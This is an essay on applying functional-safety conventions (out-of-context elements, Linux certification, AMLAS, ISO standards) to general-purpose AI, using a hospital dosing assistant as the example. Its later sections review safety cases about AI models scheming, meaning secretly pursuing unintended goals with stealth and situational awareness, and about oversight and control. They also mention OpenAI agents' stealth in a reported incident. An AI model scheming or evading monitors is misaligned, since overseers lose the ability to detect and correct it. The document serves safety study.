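A radar maker that sells to many carmakers can develop its radar as a safety element out of context. The company assumes what a typical emergency braking system would need, derives safety requirements from those assumptions, and designs the radar to meet them. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) includes integrity level, timing, interfaces and the safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle among the supplier's assumptions. A safety manual then gives the carmaker instructions for integrating, configuring and testing the element. If the radar maker assumed that the braking controller could tolerate a 100-millisecond gap in the data, but the actual controller can tolerate only 50, either the radar or the controller has to change.

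The name "out of context" is a little misleading because, as Albertella, Stoppa and Brink (2026) point out in *What approach can we recommend for Enabling Linux in Safety Applications*, it means "for an assumed context".

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a similar arrangement for "compliant items". A compliant item is a component that its supplier claims meets particular clauses of the standard. Its safety manual describes what the item does, how it can fail and what limits apply to its use, so that an integrator can work out what the item contributes to the larger system.

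On the railways, a supplier's safety case lists application conditions, which the user must meet for the supplier's claims to hold. A user who can't meet a condition must pass it on to someone who can. For example, the maker of an axle counter might require a yearly inspection of its sensors. The company that builds the signalling system can't carry out that inspection, so it passes the condition on to the railway operator in its own safety case.

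IEC 62304 requires much less of the supplier. Under this standard, software of unknown provenance is either generally available software not developed for the medical device or older software without adequate development records. For software whose failure could injure someone, the device manufacturer specifies what such a component must do in the device and what hardware and software it needs. The manufacturer also records the exact version and reviews any list of known faults the supplier publishes.

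This last arrangement fits the dosing assistant's model best. The hospital can set the requirement "at most 1 wrong draft in 200 for adult patients" without asking anyone. But it can't record an exact version if the provider doesn't identify one. It would also have difficulty listing known faults, because a fault is a departure from a specification and the model has no specification for antibiotic orders. The other three arrangements need a provider willing to make safety claims, but developers of the most advanced models don't currently supply component safety cases, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

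### Linux as an earlier case

Engineers have faced a version of this problem with Linux. Its core, the kernel, divides a computer's memory and processor time among programs. Linux runs phones, supercomputers and many other devices, but it was not designed for safety. In February 2019 the Linux Foundation, with Arm, Toyota and others, launched the ELISA project to help companies build and certify safety-critical systems that use Linux (Olin, 2019, *The Linux Foundation Launches ELISA Project Enabling Linux In Safety-Critical Systems*).

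In answer to common questions from newcomers to ELISA, Albertella and colleagues say that the Linux kernel's long record of use doesn't prove it safe and that the project can't simply produce a safe Linux, because safety depends on the particular system. Ahmann (2026), in *ELISA Project Overview*, also warns companies that the project can't make their systems safe or take over their legal responsibilities.

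A component's long record of use is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *A Systematic Approach to Using the Linux Kernel in a Safety Scenario* (Stoppa, 2023) explains that a "proven in use" claim needs a large fleet with one specific combination of hardware and software, data on how it performed, and proof that the new system and its safety scenarios are equivalent to those in the fleet. According to OSADL, an organisation for open-source software in industry, even a slight change means starting the data collection again. Linux changes often. Developers averaged 8.6 changes an hour over the 63 days they spent preparing version 6.13 of the kernel, according to *Approaches on Assessing Safe Usage of Linux* (Stewart, 2026).

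The same reasoning applies to a model with millions of satisfied users, because very few of them used it to draft antibiotic orders and many used earlier versions.

Allocating a requirement to Linux also means knowing what its code is supposed to do. The kernel's developers have no systematic way of recording this, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Aspects of Dependable Linux Systems* (2024). ELISA members have been writing requirements for parts of the kernel since 2024. They had difficulty getting these accepted into the kernel's own files and decided to keep them separately, according to the ELISA Project's account of a June 2026 workshop. The component's boundary is also debatable. A contributor to the System Safety Mailing List's *State of the art for "safe Linux"* would include the boot loader, drivers and applications along with the kernel, and adds that the compiler can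 affect the result.

Another difficulty is that the kernel's structure lets any part of it overwrite almost any memory. Stoppa demonstrated this by using kernel code to change "GNU bash" to "KNU bash" inside a running program, in memory that the program itself could only read. A fault in an unimportant part of the kernel could corrupt a safety program's data in the same way. Stoppa warns that a top-down method such as STPA can miss such faults, and recommends checking its results against a list of known low-level failures.

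### Two places to put the safety requirement

*Decoding Safe(ty) Linux Architectural Approaches for Critical Systems* (Ahmann, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using Linux. Engineers can allocate safety requirements to Linux itself or to the system around it.

In a car's instrument display, for example, Linux can draw everything, including the warning symbols, while a separate certified controller checks that the right symbol has appeared. If it hasn't, the controller shuts down or restarts the display. Linux needs only ordinary quality management here, because the safety requirement is assigned to the controller. Many designs also use a watchdog, a device that regularly sends the computer a query and takes over if the correct response doesn't arrive in time.

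These designs can stop or restart Linux, but Ahmann says that keeping it running safely after a failure is not practically possible today. The monitor also needs to be independent. Albertella and colleagues note that a monitor that runs as an ordinary Linux program is exposed to the same interference it is supposed to detect.

Companies have also allocated requirements to Linux itself. Murrali (2025) reports in *Red Hat Achieves Milestone With ASIL-B Certified In-Vehicle Operating System* that Red Hat's operating system for vehicles was certified to ASIL B as a safety element out of context. At the London workshop, Stoppa presented a different design, from NVIDIA, which protects small areas of safety-related data inside the kernel and relies on a hardware watchdog as the last line of defence. But Ahmann finds that most companies combine Linux with certified components, because certifying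 the whole kernel is still technically difficult and expensive.

Linux differs from a general-purpose model in three ways. First, a carmaker can keep one version of Linux for years, whereas the hospital depends on the provider to keep a version of the model available. Second, engineers can read the kernel's source code. Third, they can trace what a change affects. Stewart describes how an integrator can check whether a security fix changes a file that is in its product. If not, the integrator records that and stops; otherwise, it looks at which requirements and tests depend on the file. An integrator can't narrow down the effects of a model update this way, because the same parameters take part in every task.

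The most serious difference is how easily a monitor can detect a failure. The controller in the instrument display has data on which warning symbol should be lit, so it can check whether Linux has drawn it. The dose checker can compare a draft order only with maximum doses, because it has no correct order to compare it with.

### Requirements that nobody can trace into the model

In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. If the hospital wanted a program to halve the dose of a drug when kidney function fell below a set level, a programmer could point to the lines that do this, and a tester could check values just above and below that level. Someone who later changed those lines would know which requirement to test again.

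Defence Standard 00-056 acknowledges in its notes that contractors may not be able to trace a safety requirement into the implementation when it uses machine learning. Where they can't, they must preserve the requirement's intent, document their approach in the safety management plan, and provide "alternative arguments" that the system meets the requirement. Otherwise, the hazard log could list a hazard as under control when nobody has shown that it is. The standard doesn't specify what makes an alternative argument good.

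One method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It has six stages: scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Engineers begin with the safety requirements of the whole system and allocate some to the learned component. They may require less of the model if other components could catch its errors. They then make each requirement measurable. In the method's driving example, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing 50 metres ahead, and the engineers convert this into limits on the boxes that the model draws around people in camera images. They use the measurable requirements to set requirements for the training data, and a separate team tests whether the model complies.

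AMLAS traces each requirement to the data, the training and the test results, in place of the missing link to the code. This is a sensible substitute if one organisation controls the whole process. The hospital could do the scoping, requirements, verification and deployment stages for its assistant, but not the data and training stages, because the provider had chosen the data and trained the model before the hospital had any requirements. AMLAS also concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model for a particular task on examples with known right answers.

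ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach for cars. Engineers derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle function, define the range of inputs the component must handle, and refine the requirements until they are measurable. They also set requirements for data and for monitoring on the road. The specification depends on the vehicle function to define the AI component's purpose.

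ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies AI by how well existing safety methods can deal with the technology and by what the AI does in the system. Of its three technology classes, Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify the properties they need and additional ways to achieve them. For Class III, they can't yet do that. The report also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that could affect one only indirectly, and from AI that other parts of the system prevent from affecting one. One remedy it describes is a conventional supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits.

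The dosing assistant's model probably belongs in Class III, because the hospital can't say which internal properties would make its drafts reliable. This suggests relying on a supervisor such as the dose checker. The specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to turn the report's approach into requirements.

None of these documents excludes general-purpose models, but each requires a defined task before anyone can allocate a safety requirement. The hospital has a defined task and can use the documents in part, but the provider can't use them to make a safety claim that would suit every customer, because it has no defined task.

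### How much should the hospital ask of the model?

For Linux, Albertella and colleagues recommend giving it as few safety responsibilities as possible, and this is good advice for the model too. The hospital can read and test its own software, and a model update doesn't change it. But the hospital can't take the advice to its limit. If it assumed nothing about the model, it would have to plan for every draft being wrong. With clinicians missing 1 error in 20, the checker could then miss only 1 in 5,000:

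1/5,000 × 1/20 = 1/100,000.

The checker can't achieve this, because it recognises only one kind of error. Suppose 1 wrong draft in 10 names an unsuitable antibiotic at a permitted dose. The checker would miss all of those, however carefully pharmacists set its limits, so it would miss at least 1 wrong draft in 10 instead of 1 in 50. Even with the model at 1 in 200 and the clinicians at 1 in 20, 1 order in 40,000 would be harmful.

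The hospital could add more checks, but each will also block some good drafts. If clinicians see many false alarms, they will look for ways around the checks. Additional checks may also share a weakness, such as relying on the same recorded weight.

So the model needs a share of the requirement, but that share rests on weaker evidence than the others, and the provider hasn't promised to meet it. Tests can support "at most 1 wrong draft in 200" only for one version of the model and a particular mix of patients. That rate is also an average, so it could hide the higher error rate for patients with very little muscle.

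The hospital can monitor whether the model stays within its share of the allowed errors. The UK Ministry of Defence asks contractors to look for observable signs that could trigger a safeguard, and the hospital's nightly test can provide one. With 400 test cases, a model that errs once in 200 drafts should get about two wrong. If an update raises the rate to 1 in 50, the model should get about eight wrong. The hospital could switch the assistant off if the model gets five or more wrong.

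It can also choose shares that leave room for bad news. If it plans for a model that errs in 1 draft in 50 and clinicians who miss 1 error in 4, the checker may miss only 1 wrong draft in 500:

1/50 × 1/500 × 1/4 = 1/100,000.

A checker that checks only maximum doses won't reach that figure. The hospital could limit the assistant to a few common operations for which pharmacists can list every suitable antibiotic, with allergy rules and dose limits that depend on kidney function. The checker could then detect a wrong drug as well as a wrong dose.

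## What have attempts to apply these conventions to general-purpose models found?

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness to do this. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them. DeepMind cited tests as evidence that Gemini lacked both abilities, though the argument only required it to lack one.

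*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this case by six people, who spent about four person-months on it. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Each reviewer first read the case alone, and many of the problems the team later detailed were already apparent at that stage. Several of the team's findings concern what the case covers.

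### What the published case left undefined

DeepMind's top claim was that "AI model X" would not cause severe harm in "deployment Y", whether or not the model's goals matched its developers' intentions. Both quoted terms are placeholders. The table shows what the reviewers couldn't work out from the published documents.

| Term | What was unclear |
|---|---|
| AI model | Whether it meant the language model alone, or also the software around it, its memory, its tools and its filters |
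| Internal deployment | Whether the users were DeepMind's own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, what they would use the model for, and who would oversee it |
| Severe harm | How much damage, or how many deaths, would count |
| Period of validity | What would show that the case no longer held, since DeepMind extended it to "immediate successors" within four months but gave no measurable limit |

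Two context elements in the hospital's safety argument refer to the system description and the list of wards, which contain the answers to the first two questions. DeepMind may have similar unpublished documents, and the reviewers don't claim otherwise.

The reviewers were also unsure what the case was for. DeepMind cites it in the model card, but in its safety framework the company calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy the model. If it was only a research exercise, DeepMind had less reason to list the teams and their permissions, but readers of a research paper still need to know whether a result applies to a model or to a product.

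DeepMind clarified the intent of the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. The reviewers understood that the claim's wording was deliberately broad, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, and described the gaps as typical of the field.

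The original authors set no threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They cited two accidents to show that severe harm doesn't require stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which is above the threshold. But a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 cost a little over $460 million, less than half the $1 billion required.

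### Abilities that the surrounding software supplies

The reviewers had to draw their own model of the system before they could assess the argument. It has eleven components in four layers:

- The people: whoever sets the tasks, and whoever reviews the work and can stop it.
- The software that organises the work: the agent program, which breaks a task into steps, the part that assembles each request, and the stored memory.
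- The language model.
- The controls and tools: access rules, the connection to tools, monitors, logs and the procedure for responding to incidents.

The reviewers write that DeepMind's tests "mainly" examined the language model in isolation. This is fairer than their claim elsewhere that the tests covered only the model, because they also report that most of the situational awareness tests had the model working as an agent on a Linux computer, where it could change configuration files. The model must have had some software around it to do that.

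Their underlying point about the boundary is sound. Showing that a model lacks an ability doesn't show that a system containing the model lacks it too, because the surrounding software can supply information that the model may lack when tested alone, such as where it is running. The dosing assistant's model, for example, can't identify which hospital it serves until the standing instructions name the hospital. A test without those instructions would correctly show that the model lacked this information, but the assistant would have it.

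This is why inability carries over from a part to the whole less reliably than most engineering properties do. A pump that can't deliver more than ten litres a minute still can't when it's connected to a longer pipe. But adding memory or a search tool to a model can change what the combined system can do. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind either to test the whole system or to limit its claim to what it had tested.

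### An invented customer

In a second exercise, Barrett and colleagues took the customer's perspective. Four people spent twelve weeks playing the safety experts and decision-makers of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, and the team tried to use DeepMind's safety case as evidence.

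They first planned to approve Gemini 2.5 for general use in the company, but couldn't make a convincing case for it. They then limited the agent to the product development team and expanded the system to include RobotCorp's software development process and the robots' physical surroundings. This expansion let them add safeguards such as hard limits on a robot's physical output that no software can override. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the controls and evidence that a later deployment would need.

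ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 allows engineers to revise a boundary in this way, but a team could also keep redrawing it until the argument works. Barrett and colleagues' list of questions for reviewers includes "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" They found no such problem in their own case, though they left harm from human malice and from the agent's ordinary mistakes to separate safety cases that they didn't write. When they compared their case with British government guidance on insider threats, they found they had overlooked harm that a person and the agent might cause together.

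The way they divided up the risk shows why such combinations are awkward. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team allocated 1 in 20,000 to malice and 1 in 40,000 each to mistakes and scheming:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

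The branches' risks can be added together only if each possible harm belongs to exactly one branch. Barrett and colleagues assigned harms with several causes to the branch of the dominant cause, but hadn't tried this rule on mixed cases. They also split scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through the company's other systems. In the draft, they gave the whole 1 in 40,000 to the first, which leaves nothing for the second. They acknowledge that they hadn't finished setting these shares and hadn't derived the original target.

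### Can the model be on both sides of the boundary?

RobotCorp's boundary includes the Gemini model, the company's own agent software, and the permissions the company gives the agent. Barrett and colleagues call this combination the configured instance. But they also list the "base Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied" as part of the environment, because RobotCorp assures the instance and "not the model".

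As written, this breaks the rule that everything must be either inside or outside the boundary. The model is part of the configured instance, so a boundary that encloses the instance also encloses the model. Similarly, a taxi company can leave the car factory outside its system, but the engines in its taxis are inside, even if the company never opens them.

The description makes more sense as a division of responsibility. Barrett and colleagues define the environment as whatever the case relies on but doesn't assure, much as the Common Criteria allow for another company's component. RobotCorp would then have to state what it relies on the supplied model to do. But its draft includes an argument, taken from DeepMind, that the agent lacks the ability to scheme, which is a claim about something the draft says it doesn't assure. The team planned to remove that argument and rely on checks of the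 code and on the robots' physical limits.

A clearer description would put the model inside the boundary, as with the dosing assistant, and record that the supplier controls the model. RobotCorp could still focus its evidence on the instance, but nobody could mistake the lack of evidence about the model for a reason to leave the model out of the analysis.

The idea of a configured instance is still useful because it specifies what must stay the same for the safety claim to hold. RobotCorp identifies the instance by its model version, agent software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can only propose changes to the product, not add code to it, until the company has repeated its tests.

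This list may be too short. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could become more capable as it builds up context and learns about the code and its reviewers, even if none of the three changes. The dosing assistant avoids this problem because it keeps no memory between requests. If the hospital let the model remember clinicians' past corrections, its description of what it had tested should also include the contents of that memory.

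### Why RobotCorp couldn't reuse DeepMind's case

The main obstacle was that DeepMind's claim applied to use inside Google and depended on Google's oversight. DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional stealth assumes that people check the model's work at least as well as they check an employee's. Customers who buy access to the model don't get those people. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's case was about control, although DeepMind presented it as one about inability.

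The harm threshold didn't fit either. RobotCorp's limit of $10 million is a hundredth of the $1 billion the reviewers had assumed for DeepMind. The mismatch would be worse for a hospital, because a claim that a model won't kill more than 100 people wouldn't help it judge the risk of one patient's overdose. Finally, DeepMind and the reviewers had both raised objections that nobody had resolved, so the argument wasn't sound enough to build on.

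A claim that a model is unable to cause harm, even without oversight, would suit customers much better. But Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can keep making this claim about their most capable models, and cite the stealth and situational awareness of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident. A claim that a model is safe everywhere because its goals are aligned would also help, but Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that makes one. Customers therefore have to design their own controls and prove that those controls work.

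### Component safety cases

To reduce that work, Barrett and colleagues propose that developers supply a component safety case with each advanced model. The developer would treat the model as a part of other people's systems and give customers what they need to write their own safety cases. The table shows the proposal's main parts, with invented entries for the dosing assistant's model.

| Part | Purpose | Possible entry |
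|---|---|---|
| Application conditions | State the assumptions behind the developer's claims and what the customer must do | The claims apply only to version 4.2, and the customer must check doses with separate software |
| Failure analysis | Describe how the model fails, and how often, so that customers can list hazards | The model confused milligrams with micrograms in 1 of 2,000 test calculations |
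| Capability test results | Show how capable a model the customer's controls must cope with | Results for version 4.2, with and without a search tool |

The failure analysis would be the most immediately useful part for the hospital. Its analysts could add unit confusion to the hazard list without discovering it themselves, then test whether the dose checker catches it. If every result were linked to an identified version, they would also know when the results were out of date.

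Medical device makers can use software that comes without such documents, and so can companies that build safety-related products around Linux. Barrett and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe the documents as standard in every other safety-critical market.

A developer could also write conditions that protect itself more than its customers. The condition "a qualified person must verify every output" would support almost any safety claim, but it would make the hospital responsible for catching every mistake without telling it how often its clinicians miss them. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would need to check that customers can realistically meet the conditions.

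### Treating the developer as the system

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, drew a much wider boundary, taking a whole AI company as the system and its internal use of a coding agent as the process to be controlled. The company is a composite based on public documents from AI developers, current law and published research. They applied STPA and two related methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a way to look for gaps in a written description of how an organisation is supposed to work. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method is a way to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to something dangerous.

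STECA produced about 50 findings, many of them about missing people rather than faulty technology. The public documents describe four activities without naming anyone to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on who has access to what
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

Carlucci and colleagues also found someone with the authority to expand a model's use, but no one with the authority to reduce it. They add that real companies may have filled these roles without saying so publicly. Testing a model could not have revealed these gaps, because they are entirely in the organisation.

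The wide boundary also included a hazard that doesn't exist for the model alone, a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capabilities or degree of independence. This mismatch can arise when the company installs a better model and changes nothing else.

Carlucci and colleagues leave society outside the system boundary. They list losses that the developer's stakeholders would find unacceptable, and focus on the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code and computers. They treat deaths among the public as losses for society, one level above the developer, because mixing the levels would make the analysis too diffuse. They accept that this seems to understate what is at stake.

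Carlucci and colleagues could have kept society outside the system, still counted its losses, and asked which states of the company might lead to public deaths. In Leveson's chemical plant example, the town is outside the boundary, but the death of its residents is the first loss she lists. A company could use Carlucci and colleagues' list as written to protect its own code and still miss a danger to everyone else.

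The choice of which loss to study can narrow an analysis as much as the choice of system boundary. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Mylius (2025) had also applied STPA to advanced AI, but focused on the loss of intellectual property. An analyst studying that loss would have less reason to examine whether staff could still stop an agent or reverse its actions.

The next table compares what each boundary made visible.

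| Boundary | What it brought into view | What it left out or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model and a layer of human oversight, as the reviewers understood DeepMind's case | Whether the model has particular abilities | Tools, memory and the details of oversight |
| The reviewers' eleven components | Abilities that come from the surrounding software, and who can intervene | Most of the company, and the products its staff work on |
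| RobotCorp's configured agent, code checks and robots | How faulty code could injure someone, and physical ways to prevent it | How the supplier trains and changes the model |
| The developer's whole organisation | Missing authority and unassigned duties | Harm to the public as a loss in its own right |

None of these boundaries would serve all four purposes. A hospital could use the first three together by asking the provider what the model can do, finding out what its own software adds, and tracing the result to the patient. It would need the fourth to judge whether the provider is likely to notice and correct a dangerous change, but would have to rely on the provider's public documents.

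### How much can these exercises show?

The difficulty of drawing these boundaries extends beyond the groups that carried out the exercises. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of managing risks from advanced general-purpose AI, and lists determining the boundary among the open problems. Most AI risk management standards, the review found, predate such models and deal mainly with AI built for one task. It also found that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially when a system's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the products around it. The review identifies problems without proposing solutions.

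The exercises give good evidence that people can apply the older conventions to general-purpose models and that doing so raises specific, answerable questions. For example, anyone can check that DeepMind's published claim doesn't define "deployment Y". There is much less evidence that answering those questions makes a system safer. RobotCorp is imaginary, and its safety case marks the evidence for its new controls as still to be gathered. The company that Carlucci and colleagues analysed is a composite, and they warn that other analysts might draw its boundary differently and find different hazards.

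Several people also worked on more than one of these studies. Barrett led both the DeepMind review and the RobotCorp trial, and Bloomfield, who worked on both, helped create Assurance 2.0. Two of the DeepMind reviewers, Fillingham and Walpole, also worked on the study of the AI company. Three studies by overlapping groups are weaker evidence than three independent ones, though the overlap doesn't make their findings wrong. The DeepMind reviewers also set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but a poor way to measure how serious they are.

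None of the exercises compared its results with those of a team that hadn't used the methods, or measured any effect on accidents. A more convincing study would ask several teams to predict problems with the same real product built on a general-purpose model, and have only half of them write a full system definition first. After the product had been in use for a year, the researchers could count the problems that had occurred and see which teams had predicted them.
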